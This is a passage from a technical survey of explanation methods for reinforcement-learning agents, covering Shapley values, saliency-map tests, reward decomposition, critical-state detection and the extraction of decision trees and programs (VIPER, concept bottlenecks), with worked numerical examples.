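To explain performance, Beechey and colleagues hide features from the car only at the junction being explained and let it see normally everywhere else. At the first junction, hiding features doesn't lower the return, because both routes are equally good. At the second, a car that ignored the sign would turn correctly half the time and average a return of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1) = 4$. This is 5 less than the return of 9 for a correct turn, and the difference is split equally between the two features.

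With no information, an observer's best prediction of the return is 8.5. The first sign lowers it to 8, and the second raises it to 9.

| What the Shapley values divide up | Each feature, first junction | Each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return achieved | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the car's action, does not affect how well the car performs, and lowers the estimate of how well it will perform. These three answers are all correct because they are about different things.

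The difference is largest in noughts and crosses between two perfect players. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no square gets any credit for the prediction. But in a position where the agent must block a line or lose, the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the return achieved. Several earlier studies computed Shapley values for an agent's value function, but Beechey and colleagues warn against reading these as reasons for the agent's behaviour, since they explain only the predicted return.

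A feature can even get positive credit for one quantity and negative credit for another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, a clue after the first guess leaves two codes possible. The clue gets positive credit for the agent's next guess and for its return, because the agent needs it to rule out the other codes. It gets negative credit for the predicted return, because a different clue would have identified the code immediately.

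### How to fill in what is hidden

For Shapley values there are two common ways to fill in the hidden features, and they can give different answers for the same policy.

The conditional approach averages over the states that the agent actually visits and that share the known features. For the action probability, this gives

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

where $C$ is the set of known features, $s_C$ their values, and $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ the probability that the agent is in state $s'$, given those values. The marginal approach keeps the known features and fills in the others from states drawn at random, whether or not the combination makes sense.

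Suppose the car's program uses only the direction. The conditional approach still gives the distance a credit of 0.25, because on this route "10 miles" always comes with "right". The marginal approach keeps the direction random even when the distance is known, so the probability of turning right stays at 0.5 and the direction gets all the credit, 0.5. But this calculation requires running the program on a sign that reads "left, 10 miles", which the car never encounters.

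Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach. They argue that a policy's output for an impossible state has no clear meaning, and that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so they rarely ignore a feature entirely. The argument seems stronger if the goal is to learn which information accompanies an action than if it is to learn what the network computes. If the features were the coin and the end wall in CoinRun, the conditional approach could not distinguish them on the training levels. The marginal approach at least varies them separately, although the odd combinations it produces may be out of distribution unless a simulator can build them as valid states.

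The choice also affects whether researchers can summarize a whole policy by simply averaging its local explanations. With the conditional approach they can't, because a feature's positive and negative contributions to an action's probability always cancel exactly when averaged over all the states the agent visits.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. For a policy, the exact calculation covers every state as well as every subset of features. Beechey and colleagues put the feasible limit at about the size of their Minesweeper example, a four-by-four board with 16 features and roughly 175,000 states. By comparison, an 80-by-80 Atari frame has 6,400 pixels. Beechey and colleagues outline a way to estimate the values by sampling, but they didn't test it, and it requires a model of which states go with which features. A later paper, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement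 Learning* (2025), focuses on this problem.

People can misread even exact values. Beechey and colleagues report that in their 2023 paper they accidentally swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates in a taxi game, and still found an interpretation for the swapped values.

### Testing what people read into the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps of game-playing agents. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used these maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with an experiment. In one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right next to the agent, and it ran past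 the pellet.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test. For example, it isn't clear what observation could disprove the claim "A diver is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy".

Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed a fixed form for such claims: a certain *concept* is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain *representation*, which results in a certain *behaviour*. A claim in this form implies a prediction. For example, if the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves.

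To change the game itself and not just the image, they used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which a researcher can set object positions, the score and so on. They trained agents on two games, Breakout and Amidar, and looked for striking patterns in the saliency maps. From these patterns they formed three hypotheses of their own and tested each with three kinds of map: gradient maps, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and maps that mask whole objects.

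In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the tunnel is highlighted on the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. They shifted the wall sideways, mirrored it, and in some versions also moved the ball and paddle. The saliency did not stay with the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so it depended on location.

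**The score in Amidar.** In this maze game the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers every few steps, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples of each over 1,000 time steps. The agent's reward changed in every case, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. With the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. (The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, while the p-values in its appendix make all but one significant. They are weak in any case.)

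**Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, with correlations for the five enemies ranging from −0.30 to 0.12. Enemies had seemed to light up as they approached, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid close enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations were all within 0.07 of zero. The blurring method showed slightly higher saliency for closer enemies in ordinary play, but this mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

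None of the three hypotheses held up. Atrey and colleagues didn't test the 46 published claims one by one, so this result doesn't refute them, although the tunnel hypothesis is close to several of them. The experiments also covered only two games and one training algorithm.

The saliency maps may have been accurate even though people drew the wrong conclusions from them. In Breakout, the agent may really have responded to the highlighted part of the screen without ever having learned a general idea of a tunnel. In Amidar, the agent played worse when the score was wrong, which suggests that the score did influence it, as the maps indicated. The mistake was going from "this area affects the output" to a story about what the agent had learned. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

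### Measuring saliency over training, and a console with a known mechanism

Later work tried to evaluate saliency maps more rigorously. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared the perturbation methods used to produce the maps, rather than individual maps.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the heat map with one number per object. Their main tool is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. The profile of an object $o$ is

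$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of test frames, $S$ the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the relevance, $R_k(x)$ the relevance of neuron $k$, and $P_o$ the pixels of the object. If two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the paddle's pixels account for 0.5 of the first and 0.1 of the second, the paddle scores $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.33$ for that frame.

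Beylier and colleagues computed these profiles repeatedly during training, always on the same frames. Saliency maps can highlight an object simply because it is large or has sharp edges, but those features don't change when the frames stay the same, so any change in the profile must come from the network's weights. The researchers compared four learning algorithms on four Atari games, varied the rewards in a custom version of Pong, and studied a simulated human body that receives both vision and a sense of its own posture. They report that different algorithms came to rely on different objects, and that the profiles revealed unintended strategies and overfitting to redundant senses. They accept that a profile alone can't establish what the policy uses, so they also ran behavioural tests, such as changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout.

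Most tests of saliency lack independent knowledge of the right answer, and none of this supplies it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) addresses this by rebuilding the Atari 2600 console in software so that gradients can pass through it, from the pixels on the screen back to the memory and the game's program code. The paper presents two versions, and on all 64 supported games both match the reference emulator exactly, in every byte of working memory and every pixel.

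A computer's logic normally has no useful gradients, because a bit is either 0 or 1. Maier and colleagues run the exact machine in the forward direction and use a smoothed version only to compute gradients. To read a memory cell, for example, the program multiplies the whole memory by a list that has a 1 at the right address and 0 everywhere else. This gives the same number as an ordinary read, but the number now has a gradient with respect to each cell. A researcher can use these gradients to ask which byte is responsible for a pixel, and check the answer against the known workings of the console.

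However, only the console's mechanism is known. An agent trained to play on it is still a neural network whose reasons nobody knows in advance. The paper lays a foundation for grading explanation methods and includes a small gradient study of how the joystick affects the screen, but it doesn't yet grade any methods. When someone uses it for that, a wrong attribution could come from the method or from the smoothed gradients, which stand in for gradients the real machine doesn't have.

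## What outcome does the agent expect, and which moments decide it?

Several methods split the action value into parts, by kind of reward or by time, to show which future rewards the agent is acting for. Neither a saliency map nor a single action value shows this. Other methods look for the few steps in a run that the return depends on.

### One action value for each kind of reward

Many reward functions are sums. A game might add points for food and subtract them for injuries, and the agent normally receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a workshop paper from 2019, give the agent each part separately and learn one action value $Q_c$ for each kind of reward $c$. The parts add up to the ordinary action value, so one can compare two actions part by part:

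| | Food | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Right | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Left minus right | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent goes left because left is much safer, although there is more food on the right. The bottom row shows the difference $\Delta_c$ for each kind of reward.

With two kinds of reward this row is easy to read, but the reward function for the video game Dota 2 has more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation. Let $d$ be the sum of all the disadvantages of the chosen action, ignoring their minus signs. The explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them:

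$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

In the table $d = 1$, and danger contributes 3, so danger alone is sufficient.

A second set, $\text{MSX}^-$, contains the disadvantages that make every item in the first set necessary. Suppose the differences are 3 for danger, 2 for time, 0.5 for fuel and −4 for food. Danger alone doesn't outweigh 4, but danger and time together do, so fuel drops out. Without its smallest member, time, the first set is worth only 3. The loss of 4 in food exceeds this, so food goes into the second set. (If every difference favours the chosen action, both sets are supposed to be empty, although the strict inequality would still select one advantage.)

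The parts explain the agent only if they all describe the same behaviour. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), an earlier method that splits rewards to speed up learning, doesn't ensure this. It trains each part as if it were the only reward, with the target $r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$. If the next state is the one in the table, the food target uses the 6 for going right and the danger target uses the −1 for going left. Their sum is 5, which neither action can achieve. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action with the highest total and use it for every part:

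$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad y_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+)$$

Now the targets use 5 and −1, both for going left. The researchers proved that if the program stores the values in a table, each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

The method was tested in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where the true values could be computed. The networks' estimates came very close to those values. When the HRA agent was directly below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its separate values showed why. The estimate for hitting the wall included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, while the estimate for stepping up to the treasure, which ends the episode, included only the treasure.

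The method also helped with debugging in Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a rocket. Two successful agents based their decisions almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are extra points that designers add to guide learning, such as points for flying slowly. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even close to the ground. In the HRA agent, some estimates were hugely positive for parts of the reward that can only subtract points, and the researchers traced this to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. These examples show what an expert might find, but Juozapaitis and colleagues didn't test the explanations on users. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows the same information to non-experts as "reward bars", one for each kind of reward.

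*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) splits the reward in the Atari game Gopher into one part for the gopher and one for the ground. Moving left was worth 0.882 on the gopher part and 0.683 on the ground part, while moving left and firing was worth 0.486 and 0.73. The gopher part is a sufficient explanation for moving left without firing, because that action's lead of 0.396 on the gopher part outweighs its deficit of 0.047 on the ground part.

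Someone must split the reward into meaningful parts before training starts. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods either relied on prior knowledge of how to split it or performed worse without that knowledge. They propose another way to learn the split. However, learned parts have no names, so a person would still have to work out what each one stands for.

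*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent without retraining it. It trains two new critics on the fixed policy's behaviour, one to estimate task reward and one to estimate safety violations. This works for any policy, including one whose internals are inaccessible. But the new critics estimate what will happen when the policy runs, which may differ from the estimates in the agent's own network. If that network underestimates a danger, the safety critic can reveal the danger but can't show that the network underestimated it.

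### When the rewards should arrive

A value for food doesn't indicate when the agent expects to eat. As an earlier example showed, with a discount factor of 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps from now and a steady reward of 0.729 at every step are both worth 7.29. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, separate such cases by having the network output a list, with one number for each of the next $N$ rewards and a last number for everything after that:

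$$q(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

With $N = 4$, the single reward gives (0, 0, 0, 7.29, 0) and the steady reward gives (0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53, 4.78). Both lists add up to 7.29, and the agent still picks the action with the highest sum.

Towers and colleagues describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down is worth 3.52. Split by time step, these values are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down. Both routes yield 4 points before discounting, but the drone flies down because the coins come sooner.

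The training targets come from the next state's list. After the drone's first move down, the coins are one step closer and the list is (1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0). The program multiplies each number by 0.95, shifts the list one place to the right, puts the reward just received (here 0) at the front, and adds the last two numbers together. The result is (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81), the correct list for the state before the move. The network has to learn each number separately. When Towers and colleagues trained it only on the sum, it didn't learn the correct list.

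They retrained existing DQN agents for three Atari games. In one set of runs with $N = 25$, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Retraining was only about 10% slower than ordinary training. However, the explanation describes the new network, which learned partly by imitating the old one. Its action values are close to the original's but not identical.

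For one Space Invaders frame, the forecast had peaks every eight or nine steps, which is about how often the agent can hit an alien. The first peaks were sharp, and later ones spread over several steps. Towers and colleagues interpret a peak's height as the agent's confidence, because each clipped reward in these games is 0 or 1. But a low, wide peak could mean either that the reward is doubtful or that it is almost certain to come at an uncertain time.

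Comparing the forecasts for two actions can show that a choice hardly matters. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing had a higher expected reward than waiting at first and a lower one soon afterwards, and then the forecasts converged, because firing at once only brought the same reward forward. The researchers also made gradient maps for the reward expected at individual future steps. In a Breakout frame, the map for the next step highlighted the ball, and the map for 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from one frame, and the hypotheses that failed in Atrey and colleagues' experiments had also seemed plausible.

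The main limit is how far ahead the list reaches. The agents used for these explanations had $N = 40$ and a discount factor of 0.99. For a steady stream of rewards, the share of the return that comes after step 40 is $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$, so the last number would contain two-thirds of the value without showing when it arrives. Grouping steps extends the reach but makes the timing less precise. For example, six numbers that each cover five steps reach 30 steps ahead. The forecasts also don't identify what the rewards are for, which may be why only 34.9% of answers were right when Towers and colleagues asked people to name an agent's goal from them (guessing gives 25%).

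*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the two ideas by forecasting each kind of reward at each future step. The drone's forecast would have one row for coins and one for treasure. This works if the total reward is a linear function of the parts. The method can also forecast events.

### Answering "why" and "why not" from a causal graph

Even a complete forecast of rewards doesn't show how an action leads to them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses an action-influence model to show this. The model is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variable affects which. Each arrow is labelled with an action, because the effect occurs only when the agent takes that action.

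The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. A person draws the graph, and while the agent trains, the program learns an equation for each effect by regression on the recorded steps. For example, a step in which the agent builds a supply depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

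To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the depots to the number of the agent's units, and then to the final nodes (enemy units and buildings destroyed), which represent the goal. If the chain is long, the answer includes only the first variable, the last ones before the goal, and the goal.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program compares the actual state with a simulated one in which barracks would have been the best choice. The agent has one supply depot in the actual state and three in the simulated one. The other listed variables are the same, so the explanation is that the agent is trying to get more supply depots in order to destroy more units and buildings.

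Madumal and colleagues first tested in six environments whether the learned equations could predict the agent's next action. With the best of three regression methods, accuracy was about 95% in StarCraft II, 86% in Cart-Pole, between 70% and 74% in three others, and 57% for a two-legged walker with continuous actions.

In a study that followed, 120 people in four equal groups watched clips of the StarCraft agent and predicted its next action. Each correct answer scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1, up to a maximum of 16. The average was 10.90 with causal explanations, 8.97 with explanations that only named relevant variables, and 8.53 with none. Causal explanations did better than both alternatives by a statistically significant margin. A more detailed version scored 10.20, which was not significantly better than either alternative. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned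 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing from the clips. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

The method needs a correct graph in advance, and this graph describes the game, not the agent's network. A graph for CoinRun would naturally end in "coin collected", so the method would explain that the agent runs right to get the coin. If the agent has learned the wrong goal, this explanation is false, but people would probably still find it convincing.

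*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) also criticises the equations because they predict the agent's actions poorly. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to explanations that refer to a later action the present one makes possible. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023), the program learns the arrows from data, so nobody has to draw them. A person must still divide the environment into variables, which is easy in a strategy game but hard if the input is a screen image.

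### Scenes in which the choice matters most

These methods explain one decision, and someone has to choose which. A long run may contain thousands, most of them uninteresting. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick out a few scenes and show them as a summary of how the agent behaves. They measure the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

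In the food-and-danger example, the difference is $4 - 2 = 2$. It is close to zero when all actions lead to about the same return.

In the experiment, the program simulated 50 games and kept a list of five scenes. It computed $I(s)$ at every step. While the list had room, it added a new scene; once the list was full, it replaced the least important scene if the new state scored higher. Each scene lasted 40 steps, including ten after the important state. To avoid overlaps, the program ignored new candidates for 50 steps after adding a scene, so it could miss a more important state that came soon after.

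The five most important scenes may all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one on the list. Suppose the list has a narrow escape from a ghost (importance 10) and a scene with a power pellet (importance 4), and then a second narrow escape occurs (importance 7). The original algorithm would drop the pellet scene, since 7 is more than 4. The variant compares 7 with 10 and leaves the list unchanged.

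Amir and Amir tested both versions on Pac-Man agents of different skill. These agents were simpler than a DQN because they computed each action's value as a weighted sum of seven features. Participants saw summaries of different agents and chose one agent to play on their behalf. They chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first scenes of the game or random scenes, and the diverse version improved their choices further. They also rated these summaries as more helpful. The task is realistic, but someone can pick the better player without understanding why it plays well.

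A weakness of the importance score is that a single terrible action is enough to make it large. If three actions have values of 5, 5 and −10, the importance is 15, although any sensible agent would avoid the third action and the other two are equally good. If the values are 5, 2 and 2, the importance is only 3, even though just one action is best. Amir and Amir mention that the score is also sensitive to the number of possible actions.

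A more serious problem is that the values come from the agent. If a badly trained agent hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous, its values for all four directions may be nearly equal when a ghost is close. The summary could then leave out the scene that would expose the mistake.

### Steps at which a random action would do

An alternative is to judge a step by the return the agent actually gets. In their 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues distinguish between methods that learn from recorded runs and those that run the agent again.

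EDGE (2021), which belongs to the first group, collects runs with their final rewards and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to learn how states relate to rewards across the whole policy. AIRS, a later method, uses a neural network to estimate how much each step contributes to the final reward of one particular run. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) trains a network to predict the return from a video, then masks parts of the video to find which states the prediction depends on. All three methods can pick up coincidental correlations. If good runs happen to pass through a certain room, the room may seem critical even if the agent could do equally well without it.

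Interventions can rule this out. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask network, to decide at each step whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{the agent's own action} & \text{if } m_t = 0 \\ \text{a random action} & \text{if } m_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $m_t$ is the mask network's output. The aim is to randomise steps without reducing the agent's final reward. Randomising no steps would trivially achieve this, so the training must also encourage randomising. The critical steps are those the mask network does not randomise.

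Suppose a run has three steps with two possible actions each. At the first and third steps, both actions lead to the same state. At the second step, one action leads to a reward of 10 and the other to no reward. Randomising the action at the first or third step leaves the return at 10, but randomising it at the second reduces the return to 5 on average, so only the second step is critical.

What should count as critical is less clear when the agent has a second chance. Suppose it needs a key to earn the 10 and can pick one up at either of two steps. Randomising one step doesn't lower the return, because the agent can get the key at the other. If both are random, it misses the key a quarter of the time and the average return drops to 7.5. HIGHLIGHTS would give both steps an importance of zero, assuming correct action values. A mask network that randomises as much as possible without lowering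 the return would mask one step and mark the other as critical, but the choice between them is arbitrary.

*StateMask* reports higher fidelity than earlier methods in several popular environments. Besides disrupting the critical steps, a fidelity test can check that disrupting the others makes little difference. The mask network was trained to pass almost exactly this second check, so StateMask's advantage over methods like EDGE isn't surprising. The result establishes that the marked steps matter for the return, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose those actions, since an agent can make a decisive move for a bad reason.

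The method needs a simulator and many extra runs. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) lists computational cost, limited exploration and the restriction to a single agent as the method's main weaknesses. It extends the method to several agents, which explore more widely and share information about the masked states.

### Restarting training at the critical steps

If the marked steps decide the outcome, extra training on them should improve the agent. *StateMask* reports that they can help to patch errors in a policy. RICE, a 2024 method from the same line of research, uses them to help agents whose training has stalled. It resets the simulator to critical states and continues training from there. It still starts some runs from ordinary starting states, because an agent trained only from critical states could become worse at reaching them. RICE also gives the agent a bonus for exploring.

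RICE reports that its method improved agents more than existing ways of refining a trained policy. This is useful evidence because a higher score is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. But restarting in the middle of a game gives the agent more practice with later stages wherever the restart happens, and the exploration bonus may also help. Crediting the explanation requires comparing these restarts with restarts at randomly chosen steps, keeping everything else the same.

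### Changed states and past experience

A counterfactual explanation of an action identifies a small change to the state that would have led the agent to act differently. If $d$ measures the distance between states, the task is to find

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s'} d(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') \neq \pi(s)$$

For a Pac-Man agent, the answer might be "it would have turned left if the ghost had been two squares closer". The distance $d$ between states is hard to define because moving a ghost a short way can change the pixels more than adding faint noise all over the screen. The noise might change the action too, but a person would learn nothing useful from it. The new state should also be possible in the game.

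A researcher can also keep the state and change the action, for example by resetting the simulator to that state, forcing the agent to turn left, and letting the policy continue from there. Comparing this trajectory with the original shows what the choice led to. If the game involves chance, two runs may differ by luck, so measuring the action's effect takes many runs. The comparison shows what would have happened, which isn't necessarily what the agent's network predicted. According to Saulières, counterfactual explanations are still under-represented in work on reinforcement learning.

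The training data may also explain an action. The most direct check is to retrain the agent without certain trajectories and see whether it still makes the same decision. Data Shapley values systematically measure how adding or removing each trajectory changes the policy's performance. Calculating them exactly would require training a separate policy on every subset of the trajectories. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating how the policy's weights would change if one example counted more or less in training.

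Removing a trajectory to measure its effect on the agent works best when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. An agent that collects its own data would have acted differently without an early trajectory, and so collected different data afterward. Removing that trajectory but keeping the later ones therefore leaves a training history that couldn't have happened.

In their 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues report another problem with influence functions, which performed poorly on large language models, possibly because the approximations become inaccurate at that scale, training had not converged, or a change in the weights need not change the behaviour. Showing people a training clip that resembles the current situation is much simpler, and it did best in the goal-naming study by Towers and colleagues, with 53.0% of answers correct. But a similar clip may not have influenced the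 agent, which might have learned the same behaviour without it.

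## Can the agent's policy be rewritten in a form people can read?

Researchers can turn a neural policy into a decision tree, a set of rules, a short program or an equation. If they want to run the readable policy instead of the network, it has to perform well but doesn't have to act like the network. If they want a surrogate to explain a network that stays in use, it has to imitate the network closely, including its mistakes, so a surrogate that plays much better than the network explains it badly, even though it would be a good replacement.

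Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable surrogate of an opaque one. This division sorts works by how they produce the policy, not by its intended use. Some surrogates are meant to be deployed, such as the decision trees produced by VIPER, a well-known method.

### VIPER: growing a tree from a network

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the pole leaning right by more than two degrees?" Each question is an internal node, and each action at the end of a path is a leaf. Trees are hard to learn by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an earlier method of this kind on Cart-Pole, and after 200,000 runs it had reached a return of only 104 out of 200. Their own method, VIPER, has the tree imitate a network that already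 plays well:

1. Run the network (the teacher) and record the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
2. Draw a training sample from the recorded states, favouring those in which a mistake would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree (the student) to the sample with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the tree and record the states it visits. Label each one with the action the teacher would take there, and add it to the data.
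5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (80 for Atari Pong) and keep the best tree.

Step 4 matters because the student's mistakes lead to states that the teacher never visits. A tree trained only on the teacher's runs has no examples of how to recover. Without the weighting in step 2, the procedure is essentially an older algorithm called DAgger.

The weight of a state is the return the teacher expects there minus the return after the worst possible action:

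$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Suppose there are two states with two actions each. In state A, the teacher's action is worth 10 and the other 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. In state B, the values are 10 and 0, so the weight is 10. The agent is in A nine times as often as in B, and the tree is so small that it can choose the right action in only one of them.

| | Steps on which it differs from the teacher | Average loss per step |
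|---|---|---|
| Tree that is right only in A | 10% | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Tree that is right only in B | 90% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

Unweighted training selects the first tree, which agrees with the teacher far more often but loses eleven times as much. With the weights, B makes up 92% of the sample, so the algorithm gets B right. Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap between agreement and return can be extreme by constructing a task in which a policy that differs from the teacher in a single state earns nothing, while one that differs almost everywhere earns nearly the full return. The weighting is therefore better suited to a tree meant to replace the network than to one meant to explain it.

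When the teacher picks the action with the highest value, this weight equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS, so a single disastrous action can inflate it too.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-Cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

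VIPER's decision tree for Pong receives the positions and motion of the ball and paddle rather than pixels. It needed 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. With only 127 nodes, VIPER scored 20. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

### What a solver can prove about a tree

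Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree divides the possible states into regions with straight edges and assigns one action to each. If the physics of the game is also piecewise linear, "the ball gets past the paddle" becomes a set of linear inequalities. A program called a solver searches for a starting state that satisfies them, and if none exists, the tree never loses.

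The tree played perfectly in tests of toy Pong, which has a wall in place of the opponent, but the solver found a way for it to lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one node to the top of the tree to choose a safer action in such cases. The solver then proved that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has a minimum vertical speed. Each check took less than five seconds.

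The other guarantees are weaker. For Cart-Pole, the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no equations for the game, so they measured how far the inputs could shift at five states without changing the tree's action. This took under three seconds per state. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

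### Programs and named objects

A policy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) first train a network, then search a small, purpose-built language for a program that acts as much like the network as possible. In a car-racing simulator, the programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to settings they hadn't trained on. But Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperform these programs even on Cart-Pole.

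Trees and programs are readable only if their inputs mean something to people, and the brightness of one pixel doesn't. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) therefore splits the policy into three stages. The first finds the objects on the screen, the second computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, and the third chooses an action. The researchers train a small network for the third stage, then convert that network into a decision tree.

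This design exposed a shortcut in Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by tracking the opponent's instead of the ball. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, an ordinary pixel-based agent failed to catch the ball, although its importance maps had looked sensible. A person could delete the distance to the opponent's paddle from the readable policy's inputs, which forced the agent to use the ball. On nine Atari games, agents with readable policies scored about as well as pixel-based agents or better.

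But these scores assume perfect object detection, because a separate tool supplied the true positions. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) used a learned detector instead and converted the network into if-then rules. For each game, the table shows the configuration whose rules scored best with detected objects.

| Average score | Pong | Boxing |
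|---|---|---|
| Network, true objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, detected objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, detected objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Network, pixels only | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Boxing, detection errors lowered the network's score by 28 points. Converting the network into rules lowered it by another 13, compared with about 2 when the objects were correct. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player. The conversion can also fail without detection errors. In another Pong configuration with true objects, the network scored 17.0 and its rules scored −15.8.

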